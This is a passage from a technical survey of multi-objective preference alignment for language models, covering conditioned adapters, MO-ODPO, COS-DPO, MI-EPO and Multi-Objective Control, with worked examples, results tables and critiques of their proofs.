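| Only the reward weights vary | 0.796 | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Neither varies | 0.820 | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| Weights in the prompt | 0.776 | 0.30 | 0.38 |

Jointly trained adapters covered more than five times the range of the prompt-only model. They were also more predictable, in that raising the weight on an objective lowered its average reward only once over the whole series, compared with five times for the prompt-only model. Ten of the eleven LambdaMix settings were non-dominated within their own series, versus five for the prompt-only model.

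The middle rows show that the preference vector gives control only when it changes both the mixture and the reward weights. If only the mixture varies, all mixtures train towards the same balance, and if only the reward weights vary, both adapters receive equal shares of every update. In the simplified calculation for CLP, each adapter moves along $\tfrac14 g_1 + \tfrac14 g_2$ in both cases, so the updates don't make either one specialise.

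These rows also show that hypervolume exaggerates the benefit of parameter conditioning here. The policy trained at one fixed balance hardly responds to the preference vector, yet its hypervolume is higher than the prompt-only model's. Something other than conditioning must therefore explain part of LambdaMix's lead over the prompt-only model. Size may be one factor, since LambdaMix has 13.2 million adapter parameters and the prompt-only model has 6.6 million, though both trained on 32,000 responses. Standardising the rewards accounts for some of LambdaMix's hypervolume, but it was still 0.848 without standardisation. The difference in range is therefore better evidence for the benefit of parameter conditioning than the difference in hypervolume.

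Panacea did worse than the prompt-only model in this test, on both hypervolume and range, so putting the preference vector in the parameters does not always work better than putting it in the prompt. A plausible explanation is that one term per matrix gives too little capacity to produce distinct behaviour in a model that has already had extensive training. The original Panacea experiments used base models with light instruction tuning, which were probably easier to change.

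LambdaMix also outperformed conditioned models on two other tasks. One combined mathematics problems with instructions about format, length or word use. With the 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.6, raising the weight on correctness lifted accuracy from 47% to 95% and lowered compliance with the instructions from 98% to 75%, with both scores moving in the expected direction at every step. The other task was to rewrite comments so that they revealed less about their author while keeping the wording. The full version of LambdaMix reached a limit on this task with the same model. Five of the eleven preference vectors produced identical scores, which shows that a smooth change in the parameters does not always visibly change the text.

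Individual answers can also depart from the average. The 9-billion-parameter LambdaMix model declined a question about manipulation techniques in marketing when harmlessness had all the weight, and its answers became more helpful as the weight moved to helpfulness. But the harmlessness score fell from 10.6 to 5.8 at equal weights, then rose to 7.8 at full helpfulness, so the answer at equal weights was worse on both objectives than the one at full helpfulness. All three tasks had only two objectives, so it remains open whether the adapters keep this advantage with five or ten.

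Lee and colleagues argue instead that one prompt-conditioned model can cover the trade-offs without extra parameters if training concentrates on the preference vectors on which it performs worst. Karouzos and Aletras did not include that method among their baselines. Their prompt-only model may therefore have performed worse because of the sensitivity to the preference distribution that the CLP experiments found. Better sampling of preference vectors might close part of the gap in range.

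The methods also differ in how easy they are to serve. A prompt-conditioned model runs on any software that accepts text, and users with different preference vectors can share the same parameters. Full CLP has to average billions of parameters again for each new preference vector. Panacea only changes one number per objective in each adapted matrix, so a server could in principle handle requests with different preference vectors in the same batch. LambdaMix can merge its adapters into the base model when the preference vector is fixed, and the merged model runs like an ordinary one, so the extra parameters add little overhead for a product with a few preset balances. If every user chooses their own preference vector, putting it in the prompt is still much simpler to deploy.

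## MO-ODPO and its relatives: learning from pairs ranked by the preference vector

A model that reads its preference vector from the prompt can also learn from preference pairs, as in DPO. *Robust Multi-Objective Preference Alignment with Online DPO* (Gupta, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) introduces multi-objective online DPO (MO-ODPO), which creates these pairs during training. The model writes two responses to the same prompt, and the preference vector determines which one counts as better.

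### One training step

Each step of MO-ODPO goes as follows:

1. Draw a preference vector from a Dirichlet distribution and round the weights to one decimal place.
2. Write the weights before the user's prompt, for example as "Helpfulness: 0.8, Harmlessness: 0.2".
3. Sample two responses from the current model.
4. Score both with every reward model and rescale each reward to a range of roughly 0 to 1.
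5. Compute the two weighted sums and label the response with the higher one as preferred and the other as rejected.
6. Update the model with the DPO loss on this pair, keeping the weights in the prompt.

The reward models receive the user's prompt without the weights, so a response gets the same scores whatever weights the user chose. The reference model was not trained on such weights, and including them in its input did not change the results.

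Having the model write new responses during training avoids two problems with fixed datasets. DPO on a fixed dataset tends to overfit quickly, partly because the current model would no longer write the responses it trains on. Preference data for different objectives also usually come in separate datasets, so a pair labelled for helpfulness often has no label for harmlessness. Reward models trained on these datasets can together score any new response on every objective. But writing new responses slows training. An epoch of MO-ODPO took about 5.2 hours, compared with 4.4 for reinforcement learning and 0.8 for supervised fine-tuning.

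### When the labels swap

The wasp answers show how the preference vector affects the labels. The table gives the preferred response in each of two pairs, with the weighted sums in brackets.

| Preference vector (helpful, harmless) | A or B? | B or C? |
|---|---|---|
| (0.2, 0.8) | B (0.70 against 0.28) | B (0.70 against 0.58) |
| (0.5, 0.5) | B (0.70 against 0.55) | B (0.70 against 0.55) |
| (0.8, 0.2) | A (0.82 against 0.70) | B (0.70 against 0.52) |

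A and B swap labels because each is better on one objective. If one response leads by $a$ on helpfulness and the other leads by $b$ on harmlessness, the more helpful one wins when the weight on helpfulness is above $b/(a+b)$. For A and B, the leads are 0.3 and 0.6, so the labels swap at a helpfulness weight of two thirds. B and C never swap because B dominates C.

The model learns to write better responses for everyone from pairs like B and C, and to use the preference vector from pairs like A and B. Pairs like A and B seem to be common. Judging by the rankings Lee and colleagues compared, the labels would swap at some preference vector for about three quarters of dialogue pairs scored for helpfulness and harmlessness, and for more than half of summary pairs.

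The weight at which the labels swap depends on the scale of the rewards. If the harmlessness scores were ten times as large, A would beat B only when helpfulness had more than 95% of the weight. A user who gave helpfulness 90% would then get B, so MO-ODPO rescales the rewards first.

The label also discards the size of the difference. A beats B by 0.03 when helpfulness has a weight of 0.7 and by 0.30 when it has a weight of 1, but the DPO loss treats both cases the same. A given pair and preference vector always get the same label, so the loss keeps falling as the preferred response becomes more likely relative to the other. With human labels, some people would disagree, and the loss would be lowest at a finite ratio between the two responses' probabilities. For a single prompt, MO-ODPO therefore pushes the model to switch abruptly from B to A when the weight on helpfulness passes two thirds.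 Average rewards can still change gradually, because the labels swap at different weights for different prompts.

### Results on dialogue and summaries

Gupta and colleagues tested MO-ODPO on helpfulness and harmlessness with Anthropic's dialogue dataset, and on summaries of Reddit posts. For the summaries, one reward measured general quality and favoured comprehensive summaries, while an NLI reward for factual support favoured concise ones. They used two sizes of PaLM 2, an older Google model family, as the policies.

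The baselines were Rewarded Soups, ODPO Soups (the same method with experts trained by online DPO), Rewards-in-Context, and a prompt-conditioned model trained with REINFORCE, a simpler reinforcement learning algorithm than PPO. All had roughly the same compute budget. MO-ODPO's front dominated every baseline's except ODPO Soups', on both tasks and with both model sizes. ODPO Soups reached the highest reward on each individual objective, but it did worse at balancing the objectives because each expert did poorly on the one it hadn't been trained on.

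The REINFORCE baseline is the most informative comparison because it received the preference vector in the same way as MO-ODPO and differed only in how it learned. It was less steerable than MO-ODPO, but it came closer than any other baseline when Gupta and colleagues used Gemini 1.0 Ultra to judge 1,000 responses. To win a comparison, a method had to be better on one objective and at least tie on the other, and a verdict counted only if it stayed the same when the order of the two responses was swapped. MO-ODPO's win rates were 3 to 15% higher than the baselines', with clearer gains on dialogue than on summaries.

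Part of MO-ODPO's advantage comes from response length. A penalty of 0.002 per token (about 0.26 for the longest responses allowed) brought the fronts much closer together, though MO-ODPO still led. The researchers also trained separate models at five fixed preference vectors, using 2.5 times as much compute in total. MO-ODPO matched the separate models trained with online DPO and beat those trained with REINFORCE. All these results come from a single training run per setting, so small gaps may be due to chance.

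With 80% of the weight on helpfulness, MO-ODPO's model answered the example question about using a fake identity to get a job as a bank teller by advising against it and listing the risks, while the REINFORCE model explained how to write a fake résumé. But when asked about spiking someone's drink, MO-ODPO's model listed methods and added a warning, so a 20% weight on harmlessness doesn't guarantee a safe answer.

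Gupta and colleagues tried five Dirichlet parameters for the preference distribution, from 0.3 to 1.5, and found that 1.0 worked best on dialogue and 0.7 on summaries. Lower values on dialogue produced a model that could be either helpful or harmless but could not balance the two, while higher values on summaries made the results cluster around one point. This may be because the dialogue model easily learned to answer or refuse and needed practice at compromises, whereas the summarization model's outputs were too similar to begin with, so it needed training at the extremes. MAESTRO, the method of Lee and colleagues, instead adapts the distribution during training.

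### A failed reproduction

Lee and colleagues tried to include MO-ODPO in their comparison but could not reproduce its spread of results. They had no code they could run in their setting, so they wrote their own version and trained Llama-2 7B with LoRA on BeaverTails. They kept the original loss, pairing method and prompt template, rescaled the rewards, and tried several learning rates, KL coefficients and Dirichlet parameters. The fronts collapsed both for harmlessness with helpfulness and for humour with helpfulness. Training for up to four epochs raised the rewards slightly but did not widen the spread.

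They trace the problem to the labels. The loss depends only on which of the two weighted sums is larger, so the preference vector can affect training only by changing which response is labeled the winner. If the model writes only answers like B and C, B wins under every preference vector and the update is always the same, so the model doesn't learn to use the weights. On this account, MO-ODPO needs a model whose responses already differ along both objectives. Lee and colleagues note that the original study trained a larger model for longer, without LoRA, and they attribute the collapse to their setting rather than to the method.

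This diagnosis is plausible but incomplete. Reinforcement learning would also favour B over C at every preference vector, so it too needs varied responses, but unlike training on ranked pairs, it takes the size of differences into account. Suppose two versions of B score (0.71, 0.69) and (0.69, 0.71). The preferred version changes at equal weights, as it does for A and D, and this tiny difference can produce an equally strong update. If most responses are this similar, errors in the reward models could decide many of the labels. MAESTRO, which uses PPO, produced a well-spread front from the same base model. This also suggests that the labels contribute to the collapse, since the model alone can't explain it, but Lee and colleagues did not test the effect of the labels separately.

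### COS-DPO: fixed datasets and an adjustable KL penalty

Conditioning also works without generating new responses. Ren, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *COS-DPO*, developed their method partly for Amazon's product search, where different teams want different balances between objectives such as relevance and diversity. COS-DPO starts from a fixed dataset with preference labels for each objective. Each training step draws a preference vector, gives it to the model, and computes a separate DPO loss for each objective. It then minimises the weighted sum of the losses:

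$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{w} \sim \mathrm{Dir}(\boldsymbol{\alpha})}\left[\sum_{m=1}^{M} w_m\, \mathcal{L}^{(m)}_{\mathrm{DPO}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid \cdot, \mathbf{w})\big)\right]$$

Weighting the losses is different from weighting the rewards, as MO-ODPO does. Suppose everyone finds A more helpful than B and B more harmless than A. If $w$ is the weight on helpfulness and $h$ is the expression inside $\sigma$ in the DPO loss, with A as the preferred response, the combined loss for this pair is

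$$-w \log \sigma(h) - (1-w) \log \sigma(-h)$$

It is lowest when $\sigma(h) = w$, so training favours A as soon as $w$ exceeds one half. Under the weighted sum of rewards, A should win only above two thirds, because B's lead in harmlessness is twice as large as A's lead in helpfulness. Unanimous labels don't reflect this difference in size. If people's choices instead follow the Bradley–Terry model, about 57% choose A for helpfulness and 65% choose B for harmlessness. These percentages reflect the size of each lead, so training starts to favour A at about $w = 0.66$, close to the correct two thirds.

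COS-DPO uses small networks to turn the preference vector into a mask, a grid of numbers that scales the entries of eight trainable "virtual tokens" placed before the prompt. The model therefore receives the weights as continuous values and does not have to interpret digits written as text.

The strength of the KL penalty can also change after training, without another run. The DPO loss depends on $\beta$ only through the product of $\beta$ and the log ratio between the trained model and the reference model. Multiplying $\beta$ by $c$ and dividing the log ratio by $c$ therefore leaves the loss unchanged. If $\pi_{\beta}$ is the best policy for $\beta$, the best policy for $c\beta$ is

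$$\pi_{c\beta}(y \mid x, \mathbf{w}) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)^{1-1/c}\; \pi_{\beta}(y \mid x, \mathbf{w})^{1/c}$$

In the wasp example, the best helpfulness policy at $\beta = 0.2$ gives A 76% of the time. Setting $c$ to 5 reduces this to 36%, the same as training at $\beta = 1$. Conditional Language Policy needs to train on many KL strengths to offer this control. However, the formula applies to complete responses, so using it token by token is an approximation. The reference model also has to run alongside the trained one. Ren and colleagues demonstrated the adjustment on small models that rank web search results. They also trained a version that takes a separate $\beta$ for each objective as input.

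Ren and colleagues tested COS-DPO on language models using PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset with separate labels for two objectives. Training Alpaca-7B with COS-DPO took 8,520 seconds, compared with 17,139 for merging separately trained DPO experts and 94,156 for training one model per preference vector. COS-DPO's hypervolume was 0.1689, compared with 0.1427 for the merged experts and 0.1687 for the separate models.

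The savings in time are clear, but the evidence for better responses is weak. The hypervolume measures how well the models predict existing labels, not the quality of the text they write. If the reported error is the usual DPO loss, an untrained model has an error of $\log 2$, or about 0.693, on both objectives, which gives a hypervolume of about 0.166 from the reference point of (1.1, 1.1). COS-DPO barely exceeds this value, and the merged experts fall below it. With the much smaller GPT-2, COS-DPO has a clearer lead over merging, 0.194 to 0.184.

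### MI-EPO: responses that identify their preference vector

MO-ODPO rewards good responses for each preference vector but has no term that directly discourages similar behaviour across preference vectors. Xie, Ban and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Exploration and Preference Optimization via Mutual Information*, a different team from the one behind Bone Soups, found that its rewards varied widely at any given preference vector and overlapped heavily between vectors. Their method, MI-EPO, adds a term based on mutual information, which measures how much a response reduces uncertainty about the preference vector that produced it:

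$$I(Y; W \mid X) = H(W \mid X) - H(W \mid Y, X)$$

Here $Y$ is the response, $W$ the preference vector and $X$ the prompt. The entropy $H$ measures uncertainty. If a policy always gives B, its responses don't depend on the preference vector, so the mutual information is zero. If a policy gives D when the weight is below one third, B when it is in the middle and A when it is above two thirds, we can tell from each answer which third of the simplex the vector came from. With uniformly drawn vectors, the mutual information is $\log_2 3$, or about 1.58 bits. Increasing the mutual information therefore discourages the policy from ignoring the preference vector.

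For real language models, this quantity is too hard to compute, so MI-EPO uses a comparison instead. Training draws a second preference vector, $\mathbf{w}^-$, and compares how likely the same response is under it and under $\mathbf{w}^+$, the vector that produced the response:

$$\mathcal{L}_{YW} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta_w \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x, \mathbf{w}^+)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x, \mathbf{w}^+)} - \beta_w \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x, \mathbf{w}^-)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x, \mathbf{w}^-)}\right)$$

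This term has the same form as the DPO loss, except that it compares one response under two preference vectors instead of two responses under one vector. If neither the policy nor the reference model depends on the vector, the two ratios are equal and the loss is $\log 2$. Training lowers the loss by making the response less likely under $\mathbf{w}^-$. The update does not target the first ratio, because raising it would teach the model to repeat its own responses whether or not they were good.

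Like hypervolume, mutual information does not measure whether the right users get the right responses, so swapping A and D would leave it at 1.58 bits. MI-EPO therefore combines the new term with a DPO loss for each objective, weighted by the preference vector as in COS-DPO. The two parts can conflict. Two preference vectors drawn uniformly fall in the same third of the simplex one time in three. In the wasp example, the same answer is then best for both, but the new term still pushes their responses apart. Its coefficient $\beta_w$ is only 0.01, compared with 0.1 in the DPO losses, which should limit the harm.

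Xie and colleagues measured hypervolume, average weighted reward, and dispersion. Dispersion is how much the rewards vary at a fixed preference vector, so lower is better, and it is computed from the covariance of the rewards.

| Objectives | Model | Method | Hypervolume | Average weighted reward | Dispersion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful, harmless | Alpaca-7B | MO-ODPO | 1.54 | 0.82 | 0.62 |
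| Helpful, harmless | Alpaca-7B | MI-EPO | 2.70 | 1.01 | 0.29 |
| Helpful, harmless | Qwen3-8B | MO-ODPO | 1.68 | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| Helpful, harmless | Qwen3-8B | MI-EPO | 1.98 | 0.68 | 0.52 |
| Helpful, harmless, humorous | Qwen3-8B | MO-ODPO | 3.12 | 0.27 | 0.47 |
| Helpful, harmless, humorous | Qwen3-8B | MI-EPO | 5.84 | 0.35 | 0.44 |

MI-EPO beat MO-ODPO on every measure, but by widely varying margins. On helpfulness and harmlessness, its hypervolume was 75% higher with Alpaca-7B (the paper's text gives 68.8%, which doesn't match its table) and 18% higher with Qwen3-8B. Rewarded Soups and Rewards-in-Context had smaller hypervolumes than both methods in all three tests, though Rewarded Soups had the lowest dispersion with three objectives, at 0.36. Low dispersion isn't always good, since a policy that gave equally bad responses every time would have none.

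The experiments don't isolate the effect of the mutual-information term, because Xie and colleagues did not report results for MI-EPO without it. MO-ODPO can't serve as that ablation because the two methods label pairs differently, although they state that MI-EPO becomes MO-ODPO when $\beta_w$ is zero. With a weight of 0.6 on helpfulness, MO-ODPO prefers B to A because B's weighted sum is 0.70 and A's is 0.64. MI-EPO's DPO losses favour A because A wins on helpfulness, which has the larger weight. The gains in the table could therefore come partly from the different labels.

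LoRA on a 7-billion-parameter model is probably not enough to explain why MO-ODPO collapsed when Lee and colleagues tried to reproduce it. Xie and colleagues used LoRA with the same rank and models of similar size, and MO-ODPO was their strongest baseline by hypervolume and average weighted reward. However, they first fine-tuned Alpaca-7B to get it used to prompts with weights, which may have made its responses more varied from the start. That would fit the view that MO-ODPO depends on how steerable the model already is. Their baseline may also have used the separate labels for each objective, in which case it differed somewhat from the algorithm that failed for Lee and colleagues.

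## Multi-Objective Control: how the algorithm works

Training on a weighted sum can raise one objective by lowering another, and most of the methods so far do nothing to prevent this. Multi-Objective Control (MOC), which He and colleagues published in Transactions on Machine Learning Research, is designed to find updates that improve more than one objective at once. It trains a single prompt-conditioned model with PPO. For every response, it computes two mixing coefficients, one for the weighted reward and one for a penalty that keeps the rewards close to the preference vector. The coefficients come from multiple-gradient descent, an older method for finding such updates.

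### The shortest combination of gradients

The gradient of an objective is the direction in parameter space that raises it fastest. For a small step in any direction, the objective changes by about the dot product of the step and the gradient. Suppose a model has only two parameters, and the gradient is (3, 1) for helpfulness and (−1, 1) for harmlessness. With weights of (0.7, 0.3), the weighted sum of the gradients is (1.8, 1). A step in that direction changes helpfulness by 3 × 1.8 + 1 = 6.4 times the step size and harmlessness by −1.8 + 1 = −0.8 times the step size. A step along (0, 1) would raise both by 1 times the step size.

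Jean-Antoine Désidéri described a general way to find such steps in a 2009 report, *Multiple-Gradient Descent Algorithm (MGDA)*. Among all weighted averages of the gradients $\mathbf{g}_m$, the method picks the shortest:

$$\min_{\alpha_1,\dots,\alpha_M} \Big\| \sum_{m=1}^{M} \alpha_m \mathbf{g}_m \Big\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \alpha_m \geq 0,\; \sum_m \alpha_m = 1$$

The coefficients that solve this problem are the min-norm weights. For two gradients there is a formula,

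$$\alpha_1 = \frac{(\mathbf{g}_2 - \mathbf{g}_1)^\top \mathbf{g}_2}{\|\mathbf{g}_1 - \mathbf{g}_2\|^2}$$

with values below 0 or above 1 cut off at those limits. In the example it gives 4/16, so the weights are 0.25 and 0.75 and the shortest average is (0, 1).

Désidéri (2012), in *Multiple-gradient descent algorithm (MGDA) for multiobjective optimization*, showed that the shortest average, $\mathbf{d}$, always falls into one of two cases. If $\mathbf{d}$ is zero, the current point is Pareto stationary, meaning that no small step can improve every objective. A step that improved every objective would have a positive dot product with each gradient, and therefore with every weighted average of them, but $\mathbf{d}$ is one of those averages and its dot product with any step is zero.

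If $\mathbf{d}$ is not zero, it improves every objective. Moving a small fraction $t$ of the way from $\mathbf{d}$ towards any gradient $\mathbf{g}_m$ gives another weighted average, which can't be shorter than $\mathbf{d}$:

$$\|\mathbf{d} + t(\mathbf{g}_m - \mathbf{d})\|^2 \geq \|\mathbf{d}\|^2$$

For very small $t$ this requires $\mathbf{d}^\top(\mathbf{g}_m - \mathbf{d}) \geq 0$, and so

$$\mathbf{d}^\top \mathbf{g}_m \geq \|\mathbf{d}\|^2 > 0$$

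The left side is the gain on objective $m$, so this gain is positive. The gain is exactly $\|\mathbf{d}\|^2$ for every objective with a min-norm weight above zero, which is why both objectives gained 1 in the example.

The guarantee is limited because a stationary point may not be on the Pareto front, although every point on the front is stationary. The method also doesn't account for the user's preferences, because the min-norm problem doesn't include a preference vector.

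Sener and Koltun (2018), in *Multi-Task Learning as Multi-Objective Optimization*, adapted multiple-gradient descent to deep networks that perform several image tasks. Computing a separate gradient for each task takes one backward pass through the network per task, and each gradient has millions of entries. In their networks, however, the shared parameters $\theta$ first produce a representation $\mathbf{z}$ of the image, and all tasks work from that. The chain rule then gives an upper bound on the quantity to minimise, where $f_m$ is the objective for task $m$:

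$$\Big\|\sum_m \alpha_m \nabla_\theta f_m\Big\|^2 \leq \Big\|\frac{\partial \mathbf{z}}{\partial \theta}\Big\|^2\, \Big\|\sum_m \alpha_m \nabla_{\mathbf{z}} f_m\Big\|^2$$

The first factor on the right does not depend on the $\alpha_m$, so Sener and Koltun drop it and minimise the second, which takes a single backward pass. On a face dataset with 40 attributes to recognise, this cut training from 429.9 hours to 16.1, and average error fell from 8.33% to 8.25%.

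They also claim that the weights computed from gradients with respect to $\mathbf{z}$ keep the guarantee, provided that the matrix $\partial \mathbf{z}/\partial\theta$ has full rank. But the proof wrongly assumes that a step with a positive gain measured in $\mathbf{z}$ also has a positive gain measured in $\theta$. Suppose the gradients with respect to $\mathbf{z}$ are again (3, 1) and (−1, 1), and the representation is $z_1 = \theta_1 + 2\theta_2$, $z_2 = \theta_2$. The matrix has full rank, and the weights are still 0.25 and 0.75. But the gradients with respect to $\theta$ are (3, 7) and (−1, −1). Their weighted average is (0, 1), which raises the first objective by 7 and lowers the second by 1. The bound is therefore an approximation that worked well in tests but does not guarantee improvement. MOC relies on the same approximation.

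### Reducing many objectives to two

He and colleagues want to control the rewards themselves. They argue that the losses in reinforcement learning are poor targets for control because a low loss doesn't mean that the policy earns high rewards. They therefore ask for the best possible value on every objective, on condition that the average rewards stay close to the preference vector:

$$\max_\theta\; \big(J_1(\theta, \mathbf{w}), \dots, J_M(\theta, \mathbf{w})\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad E(\mathbf{w}) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \big(\bar{r}_m(\mathbf{w}) - w_m\big)^2 \leq \phi$$

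Here $J_m$ is the ordinary RLHF objective for reward $m$, and $\bar{r}_m(\mathbf{w})$ is the model's average reward when its prompt contains $\mathbf{w}$. The condition applies to every preference vector on a fixed training list, and the threshold $\phi$ is 0.1. The preference vector therefore gives both the weights of the objectives, as in the other methods, and target values for the rewards.

At equal weights, answers A and D to the wasp question each have an error $E$ of 0.205 and fail the condition, while B, with an error of 0.04, and C, with 0.005, pass. The condition therefore rules out one-sided answers, as intended. But C is closer to the target than B, even though B dominates C, and a perfect answer with scores of (1.0, 1.0) would fail with an error of 0.25.

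Solving this problem directly would be very expensive, with $M$ objectives and a separate constraint for each preference vector. He and colleagues replace it with a problem that has two objectives, however many rewards there are:

$$\max_\theta\; \Big(\mathbf{w}^\top \mathbf{J}(\theta, \mathbf{w}),\;\; -\max\big(0,\; E(\mathbf{w}) - \phi\big)\Big)$$

The first term is the usual weighted return. The second is a hinge penalty, which is zero while the condition holds and otherwise grows with the size of the violation. As He and colleagues acknowledge, this is a relaxation and is not equivalent to the original problem. A trained model may break the condition if doing so raises the weighted return enough to offset the penalty.

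Training then maximises a mixture of the two, with non-negative coefficients $c_1$ and $c_2$ that add up to one:

$$c_1\, \mathbf{w}^\top \mathbf{J}(\theta, \mathbf{w}) - c_2 \max\big(0,\; E(\mathbf{w}) - \phi\big)$$

The coefficients are the min-norm weights for the gradients of the two terms, so in theory each step improves both the weighted return and the match with the preference vector. When the condition is broken, the gradient of the penalty term for two rewards is

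$$-\sum_{m} \big(\bar{r}_m - w_m\big)\, \nabla_\theta \bar{r}_m$$

This pushes a reward up if it is below its target and down if it is above. (For other numbers of rewards there is a constant factor of $2/M$, which the paper leaves out.) He and colleagues use the PPO gradient for each reward as the gradient of its average.

### Coefficients from advantages

Finding the exact min-norm weights would take $M + 1$ backward passes for each update, and every gradient would be as long as the list of trainable parameters. The surrogate in MOC avoids both costs. PPO's objective depends on the parameters only through the probability ratios $\rho_t$, one for each token of the response. Its derivative with respect to $\rho_t$ is the token's advantage, or zero if clipping has already stopped the update. Let $I_{m,t}$ be this number for objective $m$ and token $t$. Each of the two gradients then becomes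 a short list with one entry per token:

$$u_t = \sum_{m} w_m I_{m,t}, \qquad v_t = -\sum_{m} (\tilde{r}_m - w_m)\, I_{m,t}$$

The list $\mathbf{u}$ stands for the weighted return and $\mathbf{v}$ for the penalty, and $\tilde{r}_m$ is the response's normalised reward on objective $m$. If the condition holds, every entry of $\mathbf{v}$ is zero. The coefficients solve

$$\min_{c_1, c_2}\; \|c_1 \mathbf{u} + c_2 \mathbf{v}\|^2$$

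PPO already computes the advantages, and the two-gradient formula gives the coefficients directly from them, so finding the coefficients adds almost no computation. The algorithm then performs one ordinary PPO update. He and colleagues could therefore keep the compute needed for training close to that of RLHF with a single reward.

The surrogate changes the penalty slightly. The penalty's gradient contains the average reward, $\bar{r}_m$, but the surrogate's coefficients use the reward of the individual response. The surrogate therefore compares each response with the target separately, whereas a constraint on averages would allow some responses to be above the target and others below.

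He and colleagues never state that the norm is computed across tokens, but this is the most likely reading because their pseudocode returns one pair of coefficients per response and its min-norm routine takes two vectors. Computing the norm separately at each token would make little sense. When the return and penalty terms have opposite signs at a token, some mixture of the two numbers is zero, so the update would disappear wherever the two goals conflict.

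### The training loop

The model first goes through 20,000 steps of supervised fine-tuning on preferred responses. It then gets one value head per objective, a small two-layer network that predicts that objective's reward. A single head for the weighted sum would not be enough, because the surrogate combines the same advantages with two different sets of weights. Each iteration starts like that of any prompt-conditioned policy, with a preference vector from the training list before every prompt. MOC puts each weight behind a tag for its objective. Once the model has written its responses, the iteration continues as follows:

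1. Score each response with all the reward models and normalise the scores.
2. Use the value heads to compute an advantage for every token and every objective.
3. Compute $c_1$ and $c_2$ for each response.
4. Update the policy with PPO on the mixture of weighted return and penalty.
5. Update the value heads.

The experiments used batches of 64 and made four passes over each batch. Users only have to supply the weights in the prompt, since the coefficients, value heads and reward models are used only during training.

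### One update in numbers

Suppose the preference vector is (0.7, 0.3), with the weight on helpfulness first, and a response of two tokens has normalised rewards of (1.4, 0.9). The rewards exceed their targets by 0.7 and 0.6. If this response is typical of the model, the error $E$ is (0.49 + 0.36)/2 = 0.425, which is above the threshold of 0.1, so the penalty is active. Clipping has no effect yet, because the policy hasn't changed since it generated the response.

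| | Token 1 | Token 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Advantage for helpfulness | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Advantage for harmlessness | −0.2 | 0.3 |
| Return term $\mathbf{u}$ | 0.29 | 0.16 |
| Penalty term $\mathbf{v}$ | −0.23 | −0.25 |
| Combined step | 0.033 | −0.042 |

The first entry of $\mathbf{u}$ is 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × (−0.2) = 0.29, and the first entry of $\mathbf{v}$ is −(0.7 × 0.5 + 0.6 × (−0.2)) = −0.23. The formula for the return coefficient gives

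$$c_1 = \frac{(\mathbf{v} - \mathbf{u})^\top \mathbf{v}}{\|\mathbf{u} - \mathbf{v}\|^2} = \frac{0.2221}{0.4385} \approx 0.5065$$

and $c_2$ is about 0.4935. The combined step has a dot product of about 0.0029 with both $\mathbf{u}$ and $\mathbf{v}$, so it improves the weighted return and the penalty equally, as the theory promises. It makes the first token more likely and the second less likely.

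The step is also only about a sixth as long as $\mathbf{u}$, because two terms nearly cancel: the return term pushes towards both tokens, and the penalty term pushes away from both.

### What the update does to each reward

A step that improves both relaxed objectives can still reduce helpfulness or harmlessness. The dot product of the combined step with the helpfulness advantages is 0.012, and with the harmlessness advantages it is −0.019, so helpfulness rises and harmlessness falls. A step of (0.06, 0.22), the min-norm direction for the two rewards' own advantages, would improve both. The guarantee therefore covers the weighted return and the penalty, not the $M$ original objectives. A model can also be stationary for the relaxed problem even when some step would improve every reward.

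A short calculation shows why harmlessness falls. While the penalty is active, MOC's update multiplies the advantages for objective $m$ by

$$c_1 w_m - c_2(\tilde{r}_m - w_m) = w_m - c_2 \tilde{r}_m$$

because $c_1 + c_2 = 1$. In the example this gives an effective weight of about 0.01 on helpfulness and −0.14 on harmlessness. The user asked for 70% helpfulness and 30% harmlessness, but the update almost ignores helpfulness and trains against harmlessness. Helpfulness still rises because the first token is good for helpfulness and bad for harmlessness.

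Negative weights like this are common because of the way MOC normalises rewards. It subtracts a running mean, divides by twice the running standard deviation and adds one:

$$\tilde{r} = \frac{r - r_{\text{mean}}}{2\, r_{\text{std}}} + 1$$

He and colleagues do this to give the rewards a range similar to that of the preference weights. But the formula turns an average reward into 1, the highest weight an objective can have, so no preference vector can set an above-average target for any objective. A target of 0.5 is one standard deviation below average, and a target of 0 is two below. In the example, the harmlessness score of 0.9 was already slightly below average, but the penalty still pushed it down because the target was 0.3.

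The condition can't hold for the whole training list either. With two objectives, each objective's weight averages 0.5 over the eleven evenly spaced preference vectors, while its normalised reward averages about 1 if the running mean is up to date. The squared gap between these averages is 0.25, and the average squared gap can't be smaller, so the error $E$ averages at least 0.25, two and a half times the threshold. If rewards have been rising, the running mean lags and the error is larger.

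The min-norm weights create another problem when the condition holds. The penalty term $\mathbf{v}$ is then zero, so the shortest combination is $\mathbf{v}$ itself, with $c_1 = 0$ and $c_2 = 1$, and the whole update is zero. Taken literally, MOC stops raising the weighted return as soon as the rewards are close enough to the preference vector, which is when it should be free to raise it.

A balanced response can also cancel the update. If a user wants equal weights and a response scores 1.5 on both objectives, one standard deviation above average, the penalty term points opposite to the return term, whatever the advantages are. The shortest combination of the two is then zero, so the model learns nothing from the response even though it scored well on both objectives.

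The KL penalty may also be affected. He and colleagues define each $J_m$ as a full RLHF objective, and if each one includes its own KL penalty, the effective weights apply to that penalty. The weights add up to −0.135 in the example, so this update would slightly reward moving away from the reference model.

MOC nevertheless beat its baselines in the published experiments, so the code may differ from the printed equations, or the odd normalisation may help with steerability. When rewards are near average and $c_2$ is near 0.5, the update raises objectives with more than half the weight and lowers the others. That would push the results for different preference vectors apart and so widen the front, but only by making the less important objective worse.

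### An inequality that points the wrong way

He and colleagues justify the surrogate with a theorem that it is an upper bound on the true min-norm problem. Their proof applies the chain rule through the token probabilities. The ratio is $\pi/\pi_{\text{old}}$, so its derivative with respect to the current probability brings in a factor of $1/\pi_{\text{old}}$. In the last step, they drop this factor and claim that the expression stays the same or grows. But $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is a probability, so $1/\pi_{\text{old}}$ is at least 1, and removing it shrinks the expression unless $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is 1. For a token with an old probability of 0.1, the entry in the norm shrinks to a tenth. The printed inequality therefore appears to be reversed.

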